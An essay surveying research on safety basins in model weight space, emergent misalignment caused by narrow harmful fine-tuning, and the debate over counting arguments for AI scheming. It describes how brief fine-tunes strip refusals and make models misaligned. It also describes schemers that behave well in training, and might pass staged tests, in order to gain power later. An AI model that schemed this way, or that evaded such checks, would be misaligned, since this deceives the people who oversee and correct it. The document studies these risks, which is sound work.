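In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how a model's safety changes when its weights move in a random direction. They scaled the direction in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, so a step of 0.1 changes each layer's weights by 10% of their size. At each step, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted the answers that contained no standard refusal phrase.

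Peng and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna models with 7 or 8 billion weights each. As the weights moved away from their original values, all four models stayed about as safe as the original for some distance, then abruptly lost their safety. The researchers call the region where safety stays roughly constant a safety basin. General ability was highest at the original weights and declined gradually. In a larger test, the original models all answered at most 2.5% of harmful requests, but their basins differed in width and depth. Testing a model only at its original weights therefore doesn't show how much change its safety can withstand.

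Counting refusal phrases is a crude way to measure safety. A model that has stopped making sense also stops refusing, so it can be wrongly counted as unsafe, although Peng and colleagues found that the models still wrote fluently after losing their safety. The count can also make a model look safer than it is. The base Llama 2 model, which had no safety training, sometimes repeated its instructions, and this was counted as a refusal.

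Newer models have similar basins. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and a newer Mistral model. For Qwen2.5 7B, the safety score stayed perfect with noise of up to σ = 0.001 per weight, the noise level Gan and Isola used to measure solution density. The programming score declined earlier and more gradually, from 88% to 80% at σ = 0.003, 45% at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Larger models had wider basins. The 32B model's were nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's, and the 0.5B model had no clear basin.

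*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that safety declined more gradually in Llama 3 8B, one of the models that Peng and colleagues had tested. At three increasing levels of weight noise, the share of answers that the classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled unsafe rose from 8% to 11%, 15% and 22%, while scores on general tasks fell from 68% to 60%. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because this model gave more unsafe answers before any noise than in the earlier tests, and the noise wasn't scaled by layer. The measured share of unsafe answers also depends on the classifier. When Liu and colleagues added strong noise to the activations instead, Llama Guard 3 labelled 63% of answers unsafe, and another classifier only 23%.

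### Why a small fine-tune can leave the basin

A wide basin under random noise gives a model little protection against weight changes in a deliberately chosen direction. Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction and found that every ability collapsed after a short step along it. Safety collapsed quickly when the weights moved in the direction of a brief fine-tune on harmful data, while other abilities survived.

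Random noise with σ = 0.003 moves the weights of Qwen2.5 7B by about 251 and leaves the model mostly safe, but one fine-tune on harmful data moved them by only 0.071. The larger movement has less effect on safety because it is spread over seven billion dimensions. Along any one direction chosen in advance, the noise typically moves the weights by only 0.003, so the fine-tune went about 24 times as far in its own direction.

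Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds for every direction. Suppose a model with random noise of size σ gives safe answers with probability p. After any weight change of length Δ, the noisy model is still safe with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Δ/σ),

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guarantee is 61% for a change of 0.003 but only 2% for a change of 0.01. Most of the fine-tunes they measured moved much further than this. Peng and colleagues say that fine-tuning preserves safety as long as the model stays inside the safety basin. This is true by definition if the basin means the set of safe models, but it is false if the basin means every point within the distance that random noise can safely cover.

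### Narrow and general misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on narrow, harmful data can make it misbehave on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to unrelated questions. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

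Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues made the effect easier to study in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, also from 2025. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, and found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. A single rank-1 LoRA adapter, which can change a layer's output along only one direction, was enough to cause it.

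Why doesn't the model just learn to give bad medical advice and stay the same otherwise? Soligo, Turner and colleagues took up this question in their 2026 paper *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They first tried mixing bad medical advice with good advice on other topics, but the models became either broadly misaligned or not misaligned at all. They then added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour outside medicine:

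loss = loss on bad medical advice + β · KL divergence from the original model on other topics.

Training with a strong enough penalty produced a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved much like the original. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't find this narrow solution.

To find out why, they rescaled the narrow and general solutions to the same norm (the length of the learned change) and measured the loss on the medical examples. The general solution had the lower loss at a given norm, so it fitted the data more efficiently. They also added random noise to each solution, and the narrow solution's loss rose faster. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution drifted back towards the general one.

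This drift suggests that no high barrier in the medical-advice loss separates the two solutions. The narrow solution is stable only while the penalty is applied. The comparison of efficiency shows that keeping the solution narrow raises the loss at a given norm, and that the more efficient solution happens to be broadly misaligned. The first result is not very surprising, because an extra constraint can never lower the best loss achievable at a given norm.

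How much a penalty reduces task accuracy may depend on the type of penalty. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes a different experiment, in which one model learned from another's outputs. A KL penalty cut the rate of misaligned answers from 30% to 4%, but accuracy on the trained task fell from 99.9% to 87.6%. A more targeted penalty cut the rate to 6% with no loss of accuracy.

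Chen and colleagues moved the weights of Qwen2.5 7B in the direction that training on insecure code first moves them, and in the matching direction for secure code. The safety basin was much narrower in the insecure direction, but the model kept its general knowledge about equally far in both. This helps explain how a model can become misaligned while staying capable.

Nadaf looked for flat directions among the weight changes of misaligned versions of Qwen2.5 14B. If misalignment were a degenerate direction of the original model, the loss along it would rise more slowly than a quadratic. It rose quadratically, with about seven times the curvature of random directions. This is compatible with the robustness that Soligo and colleagues found, because they added noise to an already misaligned model and measured its loss on the harmful training data. They also found that the general solution affects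 predictions on ordinary pretraining text more than the narrow one does, which is consistent with the high curvature Nadaf measured.

### How general is the general solution?

In earlier work, Soligo and colleagues found that training models on different harmful datasets changes their activations in very similar directions, which would make general misalignment a single, shared solution. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

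Format seems to explain part of the difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote the advice as code, or the code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by about half on average.

They also found that the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful the further a question was from the harmful training examples, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They measured this distance for 822 user questions by comparing the original model's activations on each question with its average activations on the training examples. The "general" solution therefore doesn't affect all questions equally, and narrow and general misalignment may be better seen as two ends of a scale. In a small synthetic world, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment training mostly affected the trained task and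 left the others largely intact.

### Do traits change gradually or abruptly?

How abruptly a trait appears to change across weight space depends partly on how it is measured. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 99.9%, and each step through weight space lowers the log-odds of refusing by 1. The probability of refusal falls gradually, to 71% after six steps and 48% after seven. But if the model always gives its most likely answer, it refuses every time up to the sixth step and never from the seventh, so the same smooth change in the weights looks abrupt.

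Chen and colleagues found basins with sharp edges when they scored answers as right or wrong, but performance changed smoothly when they used the probabilities the model gave the answers. They argue that the right-or-wrong threshold isn't the whole explanation, because inside a basin the model often worded its answers differently and still got them right.

Turner and colleagues reported that the direction learned by their rank-1 adapters rotated suddenly within a short window of training steps, and that broad misalignment emerged at about the same time. To detect such a turn, they measured the cosine of the angle between v(t−5) − v(t) and v(t+5) − v(t), where v(t) is the adapter's position at training step t. The cosine is −1 if the path is straight and +1 if it doubles back.

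Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this with risky financial advice on Qwen2.5 14B. They reproduced the misalignment and saw a turn near step 200 in the first phase of training, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour. In later phases, which alternated between good and bad advice, the cosine rose and fell repeatedly whether or not the model was becoming misaligned. One weakness of their comparison is that the turn appeared in a rank-1 adapter, while the misalignment scores they cite come from larger adapters.

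Rao and colleagues also found that an apparently abrupt realignment depended largely on the length of the training answers. About 40 examples of good advice, much longer than the bad answers, seemed to realign the model almost at once, and it then resisted further bad training. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

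Nadaf's results suggest a more gradual change. He measured how much more probability the model gave to misaligned answers than to aligned ones, which doesn't require a cutoff. The first training step on insecure code already moved this measure in the misaligned direction, slightly more than a step on the same code with an educational framing. That first step predicted how far the measure later moved for each question, and the relationship was almost the same at step 20 as at step 375. But benign conversations also moved the measure, so an early shift alone isn't a sign of misalignment. When Nadaf added the misaligned direction to the original model's activations, the rate of misaligned answers rose with the amount added, up to 45%.

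A trait can grow along one part of a path and weaken along another. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that under activation steering, most traits peak at a moderate steering strength and then weaken, while coherence falls throughout. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) found that refusals sometimes fell as more blocks of an unaligned model's weights were replaced with those of its safety-trained counterpart. Testing only the models at the two ends of a path therefore doesn't show how safe the models between them are.

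## Does the size of a region show how likely a misaligned model is?

Researchers made most of the misaligned models in these experiments on purpose, usually by training on harmful data. A more worrying possibility is that ordinary training could produce a schemer, a model that does well in training in order to gain power later. Some researchers think this is likely because schemers outnumber the other models that would do equally well in training. Critics reply that the number of models of each kind is a poor guide to what training will produce, and that how much of the parameter space each kind fills matters more.

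### The counting argument

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines schemers as models that understand how developers are training them and aim for high reward to gain power for themselves or other AIs later. Carlsmith compares them with other models that would earn the same reward. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A non-schemer has to value the coins, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself. A schemer can value almost anything, such as maximizing the number of paperclips over all time, because doing well in training helps it pursue that goal later. In this sense, there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

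The argument assumes that scheming works, for example that a model can keep its goal through training by scoring well. It allows for misaligned models that aren't schemers, such as one that cares only about reward.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and is wary of it, because it treats every model as equally likely to come out of training. He says that if we don't know whether Bob prefers Mexican, Chinese or Thai food, it isn't clear how much the number of restaurants of each kind should affect our guess about where Bob ate. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, which he describes as "unprincipled and informal". He argues that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so without a strong reason why training would avoid this, "it feels, to me, like the possibility should be getting substantive weight".

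Training could also select a non-schemer even if schemer-like goals vastly outnumber other goals. In Carlsmith's toy example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every non-schemer-like goal, but each step of gradient descent can cut the number of remaining goals by at least half. A hundred extra steps would then be enough to select a non-schemer, and a very large training run may have over a million steps. Carlsmith made up the ratio, and the steps help only if they remove schemers in particular. If schemers and non-schemers earn the same reward, the choice between them depends on the other biases of gradient descent.

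### The same argument predicts overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that the same reasoning would rule out successful deep learning. Many more functions overfit than generalise, because a function that overfits can give any answers on new inputs, not only the right ones. By that reasoning, training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

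In one example, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training problems has about 430 million digits. A function picked at random from these would get about one new problem in 20,000 right, yet trained networks generalise on this task.

Networks that overfit exist, as the deliberately poisoned image classifiers showed. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which some poisoned networks lay close to the path that ordinary training took through parameter space, yet training ended at a network that classified 98.5% of new examples correctly.

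Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, if the only outcomes are "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of 50%. An earlier draft of their essay made the more specific criticism that the argument counts functions when it should consider how many parameter settings compute each one.

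A defender could say that indifference is reasonable for goals even if it fails for behaviour, because a model's goals cause its behaviour. Belrose and Pope reply that training is unlikely to produce a network with a separate slot for a goal, and that goals are mostly a way to summarise patterns of behaviour. They estimate the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith estimated about 25% for goal-directed models that are trained with standard methods and are sophisticated enough to scheme.

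### Counting functions and measuring volume

An example with invented numbers shows why volume matters. Suppose one aligned function and 1,000 misaligned ones fit the training data. If the aligned function fills 2⁻¹⁰ of the parameter space (about 0.1%) and each misaligned function fills 2⁻²⁵, the misaligned functions together fill only about 0.003%. A random draw from the parameter settings that fit the data is then about 33 times as likely to be aligned as misaligned.

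If each misaligned function fills 2⁻¹⁸ instead, their total is about 0.4%, and the odds are about 4 to 1 in favour of misalignment. The odds are even when each fills about 2⁻²⁰. So the answer depends on the volumes, which someone would have to measure.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has defended counting arguments, agrees that counting functions is a mistake, but replied that the arguments he favours have always been about algorithms or parameter settings. One commenter gave an example of how such a count can predict generalisation. Suppose a network can store a program of one megabyte. A lookup table of the training data takes half of this and leaves 4 million bits free to take any value. A simple rule that fits the same data takes one kilobyte and leaves 7,992,000 bits free. Each free bit doubles the number of versions, so the rule has far more versions than the table.

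The overfitting example therefore doesn't refute every argument of this type. But Hubinger accepts that nobody understands the parameter space of neural networks well enough to count settings effectively. Belrose thinks the correct version would weight settings by the initialisation distribution. Belrose wouldn't call that a counting argument, because it no longer treats the outcomes as equally likely, so this part of the dispute is mostly about terminology.

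Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, concludes that the existing counting arguments provide essentially no evidence for scheming. He argues that repairing them would require estimating the volume of parameter space that leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions. His criticism applies to models that are pretrained and then lightly fine-tuned with human feedback, but not to models deliberately trained to act as autonomous agents. Hubinger also thinks scheming is unlikely in models that have only been pretrained and worries more about later training, so the two disagree less than it first appears.

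### Does scheming use up more of the parameters?

Pope argues that schemers should fill less of the parameter space than other models. He imagines an image generator that creates a picture of a llama in its early layers, deletes it, and then draws what the user asked for. The network needs working circuits to create and delete the llama, and these restrict many parameters that could otherwise take almost any value. Naively counting the many possible llamas ignores this restriction and wrongly implies that most image generators contain one. Pope thinks that a hidden goal, and the reasoning that leads from it to good behaviour in training, restrict the parameters in the same way.

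Hubinger replies that the hidden goal may help the model determine what its training rewards, which it must do in any case. The model could store many specific facts about this, or it could derive them from what would serve its long-term goal. If deriving them takes fewer parameters, scheming could increase the volume instead of reducing it.

Suppose that each bit needed to specify a model halves the volume of parameter space that such models fill. An aligned model needs 40 bits to specify its goal. A schemer's goal can be random, so it takes no bits to specify, but scheming requires 60 bits of extra machinery. Schemers then fill about a millionth of the volume that aligned models do. If ordinary work already requires most of this machinery, so that scheming adds only 10 bits, schemers fill about a billion times as much volume as aligned models.

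Steven Byrnes, who also studies AI safety, defends the second picture. He says that most random networks can't plan or deceive, but that anyone asking about powerful AI has already assumed that training produced those abilities. He accepts that deception takes extra computation while the model runs, and that this makes scheming less likely, though perhaps only very slightly. Carlsmith sees this extra computation as an important source of hope.

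Belrose and Pope point to two other biases. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which are poorly suited to long chains of reasoning. Deep networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change. A schemer has to reason in several steps and then change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. These biases are sensible reasons to expect fewer schemers, but nobody knows how much they reduce the volume of parameter space that schemers occupy in a large model.

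### How similar are scheming and overfitting?

Gradient descent could avoid overfitting and still produce schemers. Carlsmith illustrated this with another story about Bob, who now lives in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If Bob ate out, we would reasonably guess that he went to a Chinese restaurant. Then we learn that he recently went golfing, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. His preferences can clearly outweigh how many places of each kind there are, but we still don't know what food he likes.

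To extend their argument from overfitting to scheming, critics would have to identify a property that gradient descent tends to produce and schemers lack. Simplicity is a candidate, but it could make schemers either more or less likely, because a schemer's goal can be simpler while its reasoning is more complicated. Carlsmith agrees that good evidence about what gradient descent tends to produce would matter far more than any count.

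Other commenters argue that networks avoid overfitting only because researchers worked hard to prevent it. Early training presumably went wrong, and people changed their methods until the networks generalised, but nobody has yet done the same for scheming. This can't be the whole explanation, because randomly drawn networks that fit a small training set also do much better than chance on new images, without any training. But researchers can use held-out examples to see whether a fix for overfitting has worked, whereas a schemer would try to pass such tests.

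A small change to the training data can sometimes correct a wrong goal. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* cites an experiment with a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The trained model learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed this, although a vast number of other rules would also have fitted those episodes. Byrnes replies that this model was far too simple to scheme. A schemer would collect the coin wherever it was, so moving the coin wouldn't expose its real goal.

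### Choosing a space and searching it

The 2026 post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox. In the paradox, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners touching the circle, and we draw a random straight line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random within the circle. The share of "possible goals" that are friendly likewise depends on how we describe the goals.

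One commenter replies that friendly goals fill a tiny part of almost any space unless we deliberately build them in. The post's author answers that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet a selection process can easily favour legs. The author still thinks that counting gives some evidence, but less the further the counting method is from how training works.

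Volume in parameter space is a less arbitrary measure than the share of possible goals, because developers choose a specific distribution for the starting weights. But this distribution describes a network before any training, and developers usually train a language model's goals and behaviour after pretraining, when the weights are already far from random.

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, objects more broadly that training searches from a starting point rather than drawing at random. Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to creationist claims that a working protein is too improbable to have evolved. Those claims calculate the chance of getting the whole protein at once, but evolution makes small changes to things that already work. The proteins for seeing red and green, for example, are about 96% similar. Developers likewise build new AI systems from earlier ones and from data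 that mostly come from humans.

This objection is strong against claims about random draws from all possible minds, which are Gyges's main target, but weaker against Carlsmith, who considers only models that already do well in training. A good starting point also doesn't guarantee a good result, since a very short step in weight space can remove a model's safeguards. Gyges accepts that things could go badly wrong if researchers greatly misjudge how far a step has moved the model.

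### What would a measurement need?

No one has measured the relative volume of aligned and scheming solutions in a large model, and no paper from 2026 appears to have tried. The closest attempt is EleutherAI's 2025 comparison of aligned models with deliberately misaligned ones, in which the misaligned models had slightly larger local volumes. But EleutherAI measured the volume around individual models, not the total volume of each kind, and the comparison can't show how often ordinary training would produce misaligned models.

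A proper test would need a definition of scheming that researchers can check from a model's behaviour. Carlsmith defines schemers by their motives, while volume estimators compare outputs on chosen inputs. A schemer and an aligned model may give the same outputs on every training input, so a region defined by those outputs would contain both. The inputs must include situations where a schemer would act differently, such as when it seems to have escaped oversight. But a capable schemer might recognise a staged situation and continue to behave well.

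The measured volume would also depend on which situations researchers chose. Similarly, Pakman and colleagues point out that the volume of networks that generalise depends on the test data. The definition also cannot require a schemer to look aligned in training. *Scheming AIs* notes that if the reward is faulty, a schemer may earn it by behaving badly.

Researchers would then need to estimate the total volume of each kind of solution. Local volume covers only the region around a network they already have, so it leaves out schemers that nobody has built. In the example with invented numbers, finding one misaligned function with a volume of 2⁻²⁵ wouldn't show how many others there are. If there were 1,000, aligned solutions would fill about 33 times as much volume as misaligned ones, but if there were a million, misaligned solutions would fill about 30 times as much as aligned ones.

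The estimates would also have to be much more accurate. In the same example, making each misaligned function 128 times as large reversed the result. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) introduced the estimator that EleutherAI used in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. For Pythia 31M, the exponent in the estimated probability was about 360 million, and a factor of 128 changes it by only about two. Errors would cancel out if they affected aligned and scheming models equally, but nobody has shown that they affect both equally. Scherlis and Belrose suggest checking their estimates with a slower method that calculates the volume from a series of random walks through parameter space.

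Even exact volumes wouldn't be enough to calculate the probability of scheming, because it also depends on which regions training tends to reach. For example, the loss w²(w − 1)⁴ has minima at w = 0 and w = 1, but it is much flatter around w = 1. If we count only settings with a loss below 10⁻⁸, the region around w = 1 is about 100 times as wide as the one around w = 0. Gradient descent with very small steps ends at w = 0 if it starts below 1/3 and at w = 1 if it starts above. If starting points are spread evenly between −1 and 2, it reaches w = 1 about 56% of the time, rather than the 99% we would expect from the widths alone.

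Scherlis and Belrose think it is probably false that real training samples every parameter setting in proportion to its prior probability and its fit to the data. They think a weaker claim is reasonable, namely that the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's prior probability. Even this weaker claim fails for the loss w²(w − 1)⁴ if the regions are the narrow ones just described. In experiments on small networks, gradient descent finds better solutions than random sampling does. A modest bias in training could reverse a prediction based on volume. For example, if misaligned solutions fill four times as much volume as aligned ones, but training is five times as likely to find an aligned solution per unit of volume, training is slightly more likely to produce an aligned model.

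Scherlis and Belrose also propose a more direct approach: estimating the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. They say this volume would correspond almost exactly to the probability that training produces the behaviour. If a model starts from fixed pretrained weights, researchers would instead have to vary whatever differs between training runs, such as the order of the data.

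Measuring which starting points and training runs lead to scheming could also cover arguments for scheming that depend on the path of training. For example, a model might acquire a long-term goal early on, then start doing well in training in order to protect it. The volume of the final solutions wouldn't show how often this happens.
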